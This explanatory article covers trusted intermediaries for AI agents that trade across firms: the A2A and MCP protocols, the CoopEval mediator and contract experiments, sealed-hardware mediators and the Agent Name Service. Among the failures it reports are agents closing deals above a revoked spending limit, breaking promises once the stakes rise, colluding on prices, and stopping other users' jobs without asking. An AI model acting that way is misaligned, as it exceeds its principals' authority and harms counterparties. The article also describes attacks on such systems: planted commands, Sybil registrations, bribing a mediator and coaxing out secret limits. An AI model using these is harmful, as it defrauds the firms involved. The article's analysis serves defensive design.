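# Trusted intermediaries for coordinating autonomous AI agents across organizations

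## What a trusted intermediary between AI agents does

A trusted intermediary between AI agents is a third party or shared system that two organizations rely on when their agents deal with each other, and that neither organization controls. Banks, company registers and escrow services have long done this work for people and firms. Companies have started using AI systems to order, pay and negotiate, so whether similar institutions can do the same for software has become a practical question.

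Suppose firm A needs server hardware and leaves the purchase to an AI agent with a budget of $20,000. The agent finds an offer from firm B, whose agent handles sales. The two firms have never done business with each other. Their agents exchange messages over a few days, agree on a quantity, a price and a delivery date, and close the deal.

A cannot tell from those messages whether the selling agent acts for B, or whether B has any servers to sell. B cannot tell whether the buying agent is allowed to spend this much, or whether A withdrew the agent's permission yesterday. Neither firm can inspect the other's agent, read its logs or order it to stop. If B takes the money and ships nothing, A has to persuade B or a court to provide a remedy, and for that it must show who agreed to what.

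An agent here is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions such as ordering, paying or negotiating. Its principal is the person or organization it acts for, so A is the principal of the buying agent. The counterparty is the other side of the dealing, which for A means both B and B's agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent repeatedly plans a step, acts and observes the result. Much of its behavior is therefore determined while it runs. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the principal's instructions to a contract, which can never cover every case, so even A cannot be sure what its own agent will agree to.

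Strangers have long needed this kind of help to trade. Hadfield and Koh trace legal identity to the growth of trade and cities, when people could no longer count on knowing everyone they dealt with. Firms today must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, and credit rating agencies could not work without such registers. A and B can be identified, sued and rated in this way, but their agents cannot, and the law is unsettled on when a firm is liable for an agent that exceeded its instructions.

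Purchases with an agent on both sides are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues interviewed companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connect agents, even internally. The closest case they describe is Pactum, whose agents negotiate with human suppliers for Walmart.

### What MCP and A2A standardize

Two open standards cover the exchange of messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in late 2024, connects an application built on a language model to outside data and tools, such as a price database. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects independent agents to one another. More than 150 organizations back A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation now hosts both standards.

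The Agentic AI Foundation describes A2A in terms of four basic objects. An agent card gives an agent's name, skills, network address and required login method. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as "working" or "completed". Agents exchange messages about the task, and whatever the task produces is called an artifact. A2A deliberately hides each agent's model, memory, tools and plan. This suits firms that want to trade without opening up their systems, but it leaves A with little information about B beyond B's card.

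B, or someone posing as B, writes that card. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, notes that signing the card is optional even though every later step depends on it. MCP has a similar gap. Its core specification defines neither an identity for agents nor a way for two agents to authenticate each other, according to *InterSAGE* (2026). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an MCP server can describe one tool and run another. Neither protocol provides attestation, which is technical proof that the other side runs the software it claims to run. Firms also have to negotiate identity and liability among themselves.

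In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) checked five protocols against six functions that a self-governing group of agents would need. MCP and A2A each scored one point out of twelve. That score overstates the gap for ordinary trade, because three of the functions (structured debate, voting and the preservation of minority views) hardly matter when one firm buys servers from another. The other three do matter there, and A2A has no procedure for admitting or expelling agents, since an agent exists as soon as someone publishes a card for it. Neither protocol has a log that would reveal tampering or a rule for passing doubtful decisions up to a human. Developers could add such functions to A2A as extensions, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had yet proposed one.

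### Infrastructure outside the agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines "agent infrastructure" as technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how the agents deal with the world. The paper lists three functions for it: attribution, interaction and response.

Attribution ties actions and claims to someone, mainly through identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a legal person who can answer for them. A credential is a signed statement about an agent or its principal that others can check, such as a statement that the agent may spend up to $20,000 for firm A. Revocation withdraws a credential or permission and makes the withdrawal known to those who rely on it. None of this requires firm A to publish its name. Chan and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could hold the identity and release it only when someone needs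 it, for example to bring a legal claim, much as internet providers hand over customer details in a criminal investigation.

Interaction covers how the agents deal with each other: common message formats, points at which a human can step in, and ways to make promises binding. Suppose A wants to pay only after B ships, but B wants the money first. Chan and colleagues name this inability to commit credibly as a key reason why rational parties fail to reach agreements that would benefit them both. The traditional remedy is escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the parties meet agreed conditions.

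After something has gone wrong, a trusted intermediary can respond through incident reports and through rollbacks, which void or undo an action. Rollbacks make it hard for a merchant to plan its stock, because its orders may be undone, and a principal who can always reverse a purchase has less reason to watch its agent.

Training each agent well is not enough to coordinate agents across firms. Chan and colleagues compare training agents to training drivers, and intermediaries to traffic lights, which order the traffic among drivers who know nothing about one another. If firm A trains its buying agent to be scrupulous, firm B cannot check that it did, and A has no say in how B trains its own agent. Even well-trained agents can be manipulated by hostile text, so a cautious firm will want further assurance before it lets one spend money. Well-trained agents can also produce bad outcomes together,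 as when several sellers' agents each pursue their own firm's profit and all settle on the same high price.

Chan and colleagues treat infrastructure and training as complements. However, much infrastructure works only if the other side adopts it too. For example, a credential is useless to a seller whose system cannot read it. Human checkpoints and rollbacks are easier to start with, because a firm benefits from them even when few others have them.

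### Who governs the dealing

How much a firm can do for itself depends on where its agent interacts with the other agent. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organization, wrote for the Australian government and distinguish three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Grounds for trust | The server purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
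| Singular governance | One organization, for every agent | It knows where each agent came from | A's buying agent orders from A's own warehouse agent |
| Federated governance | Several organizations by agreement, or a platform through its terms | The shared framework | A and B both trade on a marketplace that binds them to its terms |
| Open environment | Nobody | Checks on the counterparty, if any are possible | A's agent comes across B's on the open web |

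Within its own organization, A can set a spending limit and make the warehouse agent refuse any order above it. On the marketplace, A can still set the limit, but only the operator can require B's agent to ask for confirmation or give buyers a cooling-off period before a sale becomes final. On the open web, no one can require either. Records also become harder to combine. A single firm can keep one log of everything, members of a marketplace need an agreement to join their logs, and strangers may have no compatible logs.

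At the far end, A's main remaining option is to restrict its own agent. It can cap spending, require human approval for large orders and limit which services the agent may contact. Reid and colleagues advise firms in open environments to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. A firm can keep its agent's job very narrow, or join others in adopting voluntary standards and the public infrastructure to support them. Some firms will enter this tier without deciding to, as when a customer sends their own agent to deal with a customer service agent built for people.

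### How dealings between agents fail

The failures that intermediaries might prevent or repair are of several kinds, and the evidence for them is uneven.

- Misread terms: both agents use the same word and act on different meanings. A's agent takes "deadline" to be the day the servers arrive, B's agent the day they leave the warehouse.
- Broken promises: an agent says whatever secures the deal, or behaves well until the stakes are high enough to make cheating pay. A selling agent might fill ten small orders correctly and keep the money from the eleventh, large one.
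- Overuse of a shared resource: this is a social dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by not cooperating, yet all would be better off if all cooperated. In simulated fisheries and pastures that Reid and colleagues cite, language models with neutral instructions mostly used up the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was open to them.
- Collusion: agents settle on a joint strategy that harms outsiders, sometimes without exchanging a word. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers; those algorithms were not language models, for which the evidence so far comes from simulations.
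- Spreading errors or malicious instructions: one agent passes on a mistake or a planted command, and the next acts on it. Researchers counted 506 attempts to plant commands within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.
- Unauthorized deals: an agent commits its principal to something the principal did not approve. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a buyer of server hardware notices mid-negotiation that it meant to allow $10,000, not $20,000, and corrects the limit, but its agent checked the limit only once, at the start, and closes above it.
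- Actions nobody can trace: each firm's records stop at its own boundary. If the servers go to a wrong address, A's log, B's log and the carrier's log may each look correct alone.

Several of these problems get worse when the agents resemble each other. A and B may well have built their agents on the same commercial model without knowing it. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A second agent is therefore a poorer check on the first than a second person would be. Hadfield and Koh warn that mistakes shared by copies of an agent do not cancel out across an economy.

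### The kinds of intermediary

The natural remedy for A's first worry, whether the selling agent belongs to B at all, is a registry, which is a shared list of agents or their owners that others can look up. If the registry also published revocations, B could see that A had lowered the limit.

A reputation system is a shared record of past conduct that others consult before making a deal. It gives B a reason to keep its promises, provided that B's agent cannot escape a bad record by returning under a new name. It is not obvious how long the record should last. Hadfield and Koh ask whether one accidental breach should bar an agent permanently, and point to economic models in which erasing old records leaves some traders better off.

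Other intermediaries carry out part of the transaction themselves. In game theory, a mediator is a third party that players may let act for them according to a plan known in advance. An escrow service holds A's payment until an evaluator, which may be a person, a program or another agent, decides whether B has met the conditions. The evaluator can easily check that twenty servers arrived, but judging the quality of a market study can be as hard as writing one. A clearinghouse nets and settles obligations among its members. Some clearinghouses also guarantee trades by acting as a central counterparty, which becomes buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer. If B failed to perform, A would then look to the clearinghouse for performance.

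Common rules can perform some of an intermediary's functions without anyone holding money or making decisions. Traders can agree on what "delivery" means. They can also agree that an order is valid only with a mandate, a signed record of what a principal has authorized an agent to buy or pay. A marketplace can adopt a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically pauses or slows activity once it crosses a threshold. Payment networks typically combine several such functions, with membership, message formats and dispute procedures under one operator.

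### Attack and capture

An intermediary that many parties trust is worth attacking. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent identities. For example, B's agent could register a hundred other agents and have them all praise B, making B look like a popular supplier to A. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook. Running many agents is not fraud in itself, but the number of agents reveals little about how many people are behind them. If an intermediary holds identity data, a thief who breaks in can also learn who is behind every agent on file.

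Capture occurs when one group controls an intermediary's rules or data and uses them for its own advantage, which can happen without a break-in. For example, an agent developer that runs a reputation system can keep customers by preventing their scores from carrying over to rival systems, so that they would lose their record by leaving. Chan and colleagues compare this to a restaurant that cannot move its Yelp profile to Google. An intermediary may also neglect its job. TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, certified websites' privacy policies but often made none of the checks it advertised. A 2009 study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

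Users cannot easily stop using a bad intermediary once everyone else depends on it. The Border Gateway Protocol, which internet networks use to share routes for traffic, lets any network claim a route to any other without verification. In 2008, a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube in Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide. Engineers have since produced a version that allows route claims to be verified, but Chan and colleagues note that networks have been slow to adopt it.

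## Mediators and contracts tested on language models: the CoopEval experiment

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on four remedies that game theorists have worked out for social dilemmas. Two rely on memory, either because the same partners meet repeatedly or because players can look up a stranger's past conduct. The other two bring in outside help. A mediator makes the move for any player who delegates it. A contract obliges players to pay one another depending on how they act, which in practice requires someone to collect the money.

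### The prisoner's dilemma with a mediator

Suppose the agents of firms A and B can each send the other firm a delivery forecast. The sender loses 1 point by preparing the forecast, and the recipient gains 2 points from it. Sending the forecast counts as cooperating, and withholding it counts as defecting. If each firm starts with 1 point, the payoffs match those of CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma (A's points come first).

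| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 point by defecting and nothing by cooperating. A does better by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore end with 1 point, although each could have had 2 if both had cooperated.

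Now add a mediator whose plan both agents know in advance. If both agents delegate their moves to it, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that agent. Each agent can still choose its own move instead. A then earns the following points.

| A's choice | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

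A gets the same score from delegating as from defecting if B moves for itself, and one point more if B delegates too. A therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting. If both agents follow this reasoning, both delegate and get 2 points each.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) developed the theory of such mediators in *Strong mediated equilibrium*. Their mediator cannot force players to use it, but it reliably follows its plan. They showed that in many games such a mediator can keep a good outcome stable even if several players could break away together.

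### Contracts that make defectors pay

A contract changes the players' payoffs but leaves them free to choose their moves. Suppose A and B both sign an agreement that whoever defects pays the other 1.5 points. A then earns half a point more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 2 points by cooperating and 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 points by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, since the two payments then cancel out.

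Any payment above 1 point has this effect, because a player gains 1 point by defecting. CoopEval allowed only whole-number payments, so the smallest payment that made cooperation strictly better was 2 points. A contract took effect only if every player signed it. This condition matters because unilateral promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, according to an earlier result that Tewolde and colleagues cite.

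Once both agents have signed the contract, A should cooperate even if it expects B to defect. With the mediator, A gains from delegating only if B delegates too.

### What the theory guarantees

Theorem 1 in CoopEval extends these results beyond the prisoner's dilemma to games in which a finite number of players move at the same time. An outcome of such a game is stable if no player can gain by changing only its own move. If another combination of moves would give every player more than a stable outcome does, rational players can reach those higher payoffs with either mediation or contracts. They can also do so through repetition or a sufficiently full reputation record, if the chance of another round is high enough. Players are rational here if none could gain by departing from its plan at any stage of the game, including stages that play never reaches.

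The proof relies on a threat. Everyone follows the better plan until someone departs from it, and then everyone permanently returns to the old, worse outcome. With an 80% chance of another round, a player in the prisoner's dilemma who keeps cooperating earns 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points on average. A player who defects gets 3 points immediately and 1 point in each later round, for an average total of 7.

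However, the theorem does not rule out bad outcomes, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of these mechanisms. If B moves for itself and defects, A gets 1 point whether it delegates to the mediator or defects, so it has no reason to delegate. If B refuses to sign the contract, A's signature has no effect. Finding out how often agents reach the good equilibrium therefore requires an experiment.

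### Four games and six models

Tewolde and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each set a price between $2 and $5, and the lower-priced seller takes points from the other, which drives both prices down to $2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a business that multiplies it by four, and the business decides whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players can pay into a pool, which grows by half and is split equally among all three, including those who paid nothing.

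The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two configurations of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each was instructed to maximize its own points. The prompts left out the names of the games and gave the moves neutral labels to keep the models from recalling textbook answers. Every combination of models played three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

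The models also wrote the rules for mediation and contracts. Each player proposed a mediator or a contract, and all players then marked every proposal they approved of. The proposal with the most approvals won, and a random draw broke ties. A proposed mediator was a list of actions, one for each possible number of delegating players. The mediator played the action listed for that number on behalf of every player who delegated.

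In the repeated games, models could see the last three rounds, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. The simpler reputation record listed what a partner had done in its recent games. The fuller one also listed what that partner's earlier partners had done before meeting it, what their partners had done before that, and so on.

### Results

The scores below average all four games on a scale from 0, the payoff if everyone defects, to 1, the payoff if everyone cooperates.

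| Mechanism | All models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Fuller reputation record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Simpler reputation record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. Tewolde and colleagues had expected some differences between the mechanisms, but were surprised by how large they were, since each mechanism can in theory sustain full cooperation.

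Contracts' lead over mediation comes almost entirely from the public goods game, the only one with three players, where contracts scored 0.88 and mediation 0.47. In each of the other games, the two scored within 0.05 of each other, and in the trust game repetition alone beat both. Much of mediation's shortfall is due to GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best move but randomized anyway to "stay unpredictable".

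Reputation did badly for a different reason. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. The fuller record also produced lower scores than the simpler one, and in the prisoner's dilemma shorter histories tended to help. These results are a reason for caution about any reputation system that language models will read, although a live market, such as the one around ERC-8004 (a standard for agent registries on public blockchains), can summarize records differently.

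For the right-hand column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated 1,000 steps in which better-scoring models became more common, as if users kept switching to them. Cooperation became nearly universal under repetition, mediation and contracts. Without a mechanism, the same process eliminated the one model that still cooperated and lowered everyone's payoffs. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) describe the general problem in *Position*: when each firm designs the best agent for itself, the firms are also playing a game, and its equilibrium can harm them all. The paper argues that mediation should also cover the design of agents.

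The simulation only changes the shares of six fixed models. It does not include an agent built by a firm to exploit a particular mediator, and Tewolde and colleagues leave that test to later work. Stronger models have since been released, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max. GPT-4o's failures therefore matter less today than the finding that the more capable models in the test defected by default and cooperated once the rules made cooperation advantageous.

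### The rules that the models wrote

A badly designed mediator can be worse than none. If it cooperates even when only A delegates, B can defect and take 3 points while A gets nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22% lower in the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game, mostly because of poor proposals from GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and GPT-5.2. In the traveler's dilemma and the trust game, no mediator of this kind can make delegating at least as good as every alternative whatever the others do, so a player who delegates has to count on the others delegating too.

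Contracts were more reliable in some games. In the public goods game, 94% of them made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did, and in the prisoner's dilemma 81% did. The trust game was harder, and success rates were 50–67% for every model except Claude, which reached 83%. One good proposal was often enough, because players tended to vote for it. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70–90% of the time.

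Contracts also spread the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under them, more than it would have received if every model had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games, a problem that mostly disappeared once the models that defected against it became rare. A contract that raises the total payoff can still leave one side with little, so a firm has reason to check its own expected payoff before signing.

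In CoopEval, every player could propose rules and vote on them. On a marketplace, the operator would usually write the rules and could favor itself. People outside the game have no vote in either case. In the traveler's dilemma, "cooperation" means both sellers hold their price at $5, so a mediator that scores well in this game is helping sellers fix prices. Tewolde and colleagues also warn about collusion.

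### One agent for everyone or one for each user

In CoopEval, agents fail to cooperate because each does better by defecting. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents whose users competed for something but could easily have compromised. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared a single agent that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, then Claude Sonnet 5. The agents in these teams could message each other.

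| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for all | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget for AI computing | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the optimum | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Machines that test code before a release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best plan | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Full calendar of a clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |
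| Group order or booking | One user's special request honored | About twice as often as in teams | About half as often |

In the computing setting, no agent took charge of the shared budget. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In the group orders, agents acted before reading their messages. The special request was sent to the agent that placed the order in 94–99% of cases, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47–67%.

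Messages helped a great deal with the computing budget, where teams that could not communicate reached only 7% and 2% of the optimum. They helped little or not at all in the clinic, probably because all agents could read and write the same patient notes. For every model but one, clinic teams without messages did as well as teams with them, or better.

Paliskara and colleagues also tested remedies, several of which amount to small intermediaries. Claude teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent when they had an extra agent that took no jobs itself, directed the others and was instructed to rank jobs by value. For the group orders, they reran failed cases with a check in the ordering platform that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. The request was preserved in 73.1% of the Opus 5 cases with this check, compared with 45.5% in a rerun without it. Letting only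 one lead agent check out made almost no difference. In the clinic, better instructions alone raised Opus 5 teams to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

A contract would not have solved these problems, because an agent that has not read a message does not respond to a penalty for ignoring it. A platform rule that makes the agent read the message helps, and the platform doesn't need to know anyone's payoffs to impose it.

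Some situations also require agents to do different things. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between two services, A and B. A shared record showed that A was working again. In all 24 runs of one setup with the model Haiku, every agent then chose A, which could finish only six jobs, while B went unused. The group could have finished eight jobs if some agents had chosen B. A CoopEval mediator could not have fixed this because it plays the same action for everyone who delegates, and the agents needed an intermediary that assigns roles.

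### What the experiments assume

CoopEval's mediator was part of the game software and always acted as promised, but a company that runs a mediator for profit might not. Suppose B bribes the mediator to cooperate for A and defect for B when both delegate, so that A gets nothing. If A puts the chance of this at *q*, delegating alongside B is worth 2(1 − *q*) points to A, compared with 1 point for defecting. A should then delegate only if *q* is below one half. If the mediator might also cooperate for A when B has not delegated, delegating can be worse than defecting, and the guarantee in the worked example no longer holds.

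B could also deceive an honest mediator with a Sybil attack. CoopEval's mediators choose actions based on how many players delegate. If B registers a second agent under another name and has it delegate alongside A's agent, the mediator counts two and cooperates for A. B's first agent then defects and collects 3 points. A mediator's operator therefore has to know which agents belong to the same firm.

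The players in CoopEval could also rely on a correct report of every move. In trade, A can count the servers that arrive but may not notice that B fitted used disks. If defection is detected only some of the time, the contract must set a larger payment for it. A payment of 1.5 points deters B only if the chance of detection is above two thirds. If the chance is one half, the payment must exceed 2 points. False accusations would complicate this further.

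Payments in the experiment went through automatically. In practice, an agent's account may be empty or its owner may refuse to pay, so proposals such as the Agentic Risk Standard put money into escrow first.

Finally, both sides in the experiment knew the payoffs. If B gains 2 points by withholding its forecast but A believes B gains only 1, a payment of 1.5 will not stop B. A mediator could set the right payment if both firms told it their true figures. But B has a reason to understate its gain, and neither firm will want the other to see its figures. The single agent in *Worse Together* had the same advantage because it received every user's request. Colleagues may accept sharing that information, but competing firms will not.

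### A mediator in sealed hardware

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model as the trusted third party and running it where not even the machine's owner can read the data. The two sides first agree on the model, its prompt, the inputs they may submit and the answers it may give. For example, A's agent could enter the highest price it would pay, B's agent could enter the lowest it would accept, and the model would be allowed to answer only "deal possible" or "no deal". The model must keep no memory of what it has processed.

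Cryptographers can already compare two prices without revealing them, with a mathematical guarantee. Shumailov and colleagues consider less precisely defined tasks, such as telling two research groups whether their secret projects overlap, or checking a company's code against its privacy promises. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, note that running a language model under purely cryptographic protection takes hundreds of seconds per token (roughly a word or part of one).

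The practical alternative is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that encrypts its memory and keeps out all other software on the machine. Firm A can check from afar what runs inside:

1. A sends the machine a fresh random number.
2. The processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the program, and signs it together with the random number, using a secret key that the hardware protects.
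3. A verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the program both sides agreed on. The random number proves that the reply is not an old one.

This is the attestation that MCP and A2A do not provide. Duddu and He built a working prototype on Intel and Nvidia hardware and extended the check to the model's weights, the prompt, the inputs and the answer. The machine's operator can then no longer swap the agreed plan for another without detection, which addresses the bribery problem in the earlier example. But their three applications only answer questions. To serve as a mediator in the game-theoretic sense, the sealed program would also need the power to act for both firms, for instance a key to sign their orders.

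The sealed area can still leak information through how long a computation takes or how much power it uses. Duddu and He pad every answer to a fixed length so that its timing reveals nothing, but they leave attacks on the sealed hardware itself out of scope, and both firms have to trust Intel and Nvidia. The model may also reveal private data in response to cleverly worded questions. Duddu and He therefore trained their models to resist such questions and had another model check each answer and rewrite it if needed. They report negligible leakage and a loss of less than six percentage points on unrelated tasks, using models far smaller than the leading ones.

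Even a one-word answer reveals some information. If A's agent has the same secret limit of up to $20,000 and B's agent may ask repeatedly, B can halve the range with each question and find the limit to the dollar in at most 15 questions. Because the model has no memory, something outside it has to count the questions.

A full check also requires both sides to be able to inspect the model and the code, which rules out most commercial models. Shumailov and colleagues point out that if the model is open, an attacker can practice on a copy until a manipulative input works. The signature proves which model ran, but the model's judgment still has to be tested. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, now long superseded, to verify solutions to a coloring puzzle, it was right only 35% of the time. It wrote correct code for the same task more often than that. For rules as simple as those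 of CoopEval's mediators, the better choice is a short, ordinary program in the sealed area, which both firms can read line by line.

Someone still has to own the machine that runs the mediator. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a neutral host under a clear agreement, but note that no standard exists for who the host should be. The host cannot read the firms' figures, but it can switch the mediator off or refuse to serve one of the firms. The processor's signature also does not identify the firm behind the other agent.

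## Identity: the Agent Name Service and the certificate system it copies

Before A's agent pays B's agent, A needs to know it is really dealing with B. Websites, such as a bank's, already use certificates to prove their identity to visitors. The Agent Name Service (ANS), a draft open standard, extends certificates to AI agents.

### Certificates on the web

A website's owner creates a pair of keys. The owner signs data with the private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a domain name such as example.com. Companies called certificate authorities issue these statements, and every browser comes with a list of authorities it accepts.

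For the most common type of certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain, not who the applicant is. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. A fraudster can register a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtain a valid certificate for it.

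### How an agent gets a name

The project's website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, uses the example name `ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com`. Suppose firm B owns example.com and wants to register its payment agent under this name. In the version that Courtney and colleagues describe, registration works as follows:

1. B creates a key pair for the agent. It sends a registration authority the public key, the host name payments.example.com, the version number 1.0.0 and at least one address where others can reach the agent.
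2. The registration authority gives B a random code. B places the code in its domain's records or on its website, which proves that B controls the domain.
3. B receives two certificates. A public certificate authority signs an ordinary one for payments.example.com. A private authority signs an identity certificate for the full name, including the version, because industry rules bar public authorities from putting such names in website certificates.
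4. The registration authority records the registration in a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.
5. B publishes the location of the log entry in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names.

A's agent can then check that the certificate matches a log entry for B's agent (identity), that the registration is current and nobody has revoked it (status), and that the agent at the other end holds the private key (possession). An impostor who had only copied B's certificate would fail the possession check.

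A decides how many of these checks to make. At the lowest of the draft's three levels, A checks only the ordinary certificate, as a browser would.

### What a verified name proves

A verified name proves who is responsible for an agent, but not that the agent behaves well. Courtney and colleagues leave audits and records of past conduct to other services. Website certificates have the same limit. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, reported that 84% of phishing sites had them at the end of 2020.

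It can even remain partly unclear who answers for the agent. The original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), had the registration authority validate the legal entity behind each agent. The 2026 draft requires only control of a domain, to make registration easy. The fraudster in the $50,000 example could therefore register an agent under the look-alike domain too. A still has to learn the supplier's real domain from another source, such as a signed contract.

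The version number has a similar limit. B must register a new version whenever it changes the agent's code, a rule meant to stop a supplier from passing an audit and then quietly swapping the model. But the log records only what B declares, so if B swaps the model without registering the change, its certificates remain valid. Courtney and colleagues leave proving which software is running to future work, possibly using the kind of sealed hardware that Duddu and He used.

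Sine (2026), an executive at the domain seller GoDaddy, writes in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that ANS lets businesses verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version and what the agent is authorized to do. The drafts do not support either claim. According to the project's website, each application decides what an agent may do. A spending limit would need a separate record such as a payment mandate.

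### Who governs ANS

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, added ANS to its projects on November 10, 2026. A technical steering committee now governs the seven-document specification. The foundation calls the specification "formalized", but the project's website still describes the documents as drafts under active development. Early users include AGNTCY's Agent Directory Service, another Linux Foundation project, which can verify ANS identities.

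Eleven organizations support ANS, including the network company Cloudflare, GoDaddy and the certificate authority DigiCert, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *Linux 基金會推 AI 代理身分標準 攜手 11 家科技巨頭防偽冒* (2026).

GoDaddy employs the 2026 draft's first author and has a clear commercial interest, since it sells domain names and certificates. The company's *Building trust at internet scale* presents a registry meant to make registering an agent as straightforward as registering a domain. Its *Discover Verified* explains that GoDaddy's own certificate authority signs the registry's ordinary certificates. A firm can put its agents under a domain it already owns, which limits what GoDaddy gains from selling names. The draft allows anyone to run a registration authority, but it lists a working federation of several authorities as future work. Until such a federation exists, whoever runs the first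 large registry has considerable influence over prices and admission.

### The DigiNotar breach

Any authority on a browser's list can vouch for any domain, even one whose owner has never dealt with that authority. In 2011 an intruder exploited this by breaking into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the attack for the security firm Fox-IT in *Black Tulip*. The intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on June 17, reached the network with the certificate servers on July 1 and issued the first rogue certificate on July 10. The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates.

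DigiNotar detected some of the fraudulent certificates on July 19, revoked those it knew about and believed it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed one for Google's domains. For weeks, attackers used that certificate to pose as Google to about 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran, and could intercept their messages and passwords. The fraud came to light in late August, after Google's Chrome browser showed a user in Iran a warning because DigiNotar was not on its built-in list of authorities that could vouch for Google's sites.

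Browsers could ask DigiNotar's server whether a certificate was still valid, but this check did not catch the rogue Google certificate. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) explains that the server normally answered "good" if it had no record of a certificate, and the rogue one was missing from the records. DigiNotar also kept its log files on the certificate servers, where the intruder had tampered with them, so nobody could tell how many more rogue certificates existed.

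DigiNotar was a small company, but its weak security had exposed Google's users. Browser makers therefore stopped accepting all of its certificates, which also hurt honest customers, including Dutch government services that relied on valid certificates. The company went bankrupt (De Tomas Colatin, *DigiNotar (2011)*).

### Public logs and free certificates

Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of searchable public logs. Certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to these logs, and a domain's owner can watch for certificates it did not request. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates without proof of logging. Logging cannot stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but it makes the certificate hard to hide. In 2015, Google used the logs to discover that a subsidiary of Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued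 a certificate for google.com without permission.

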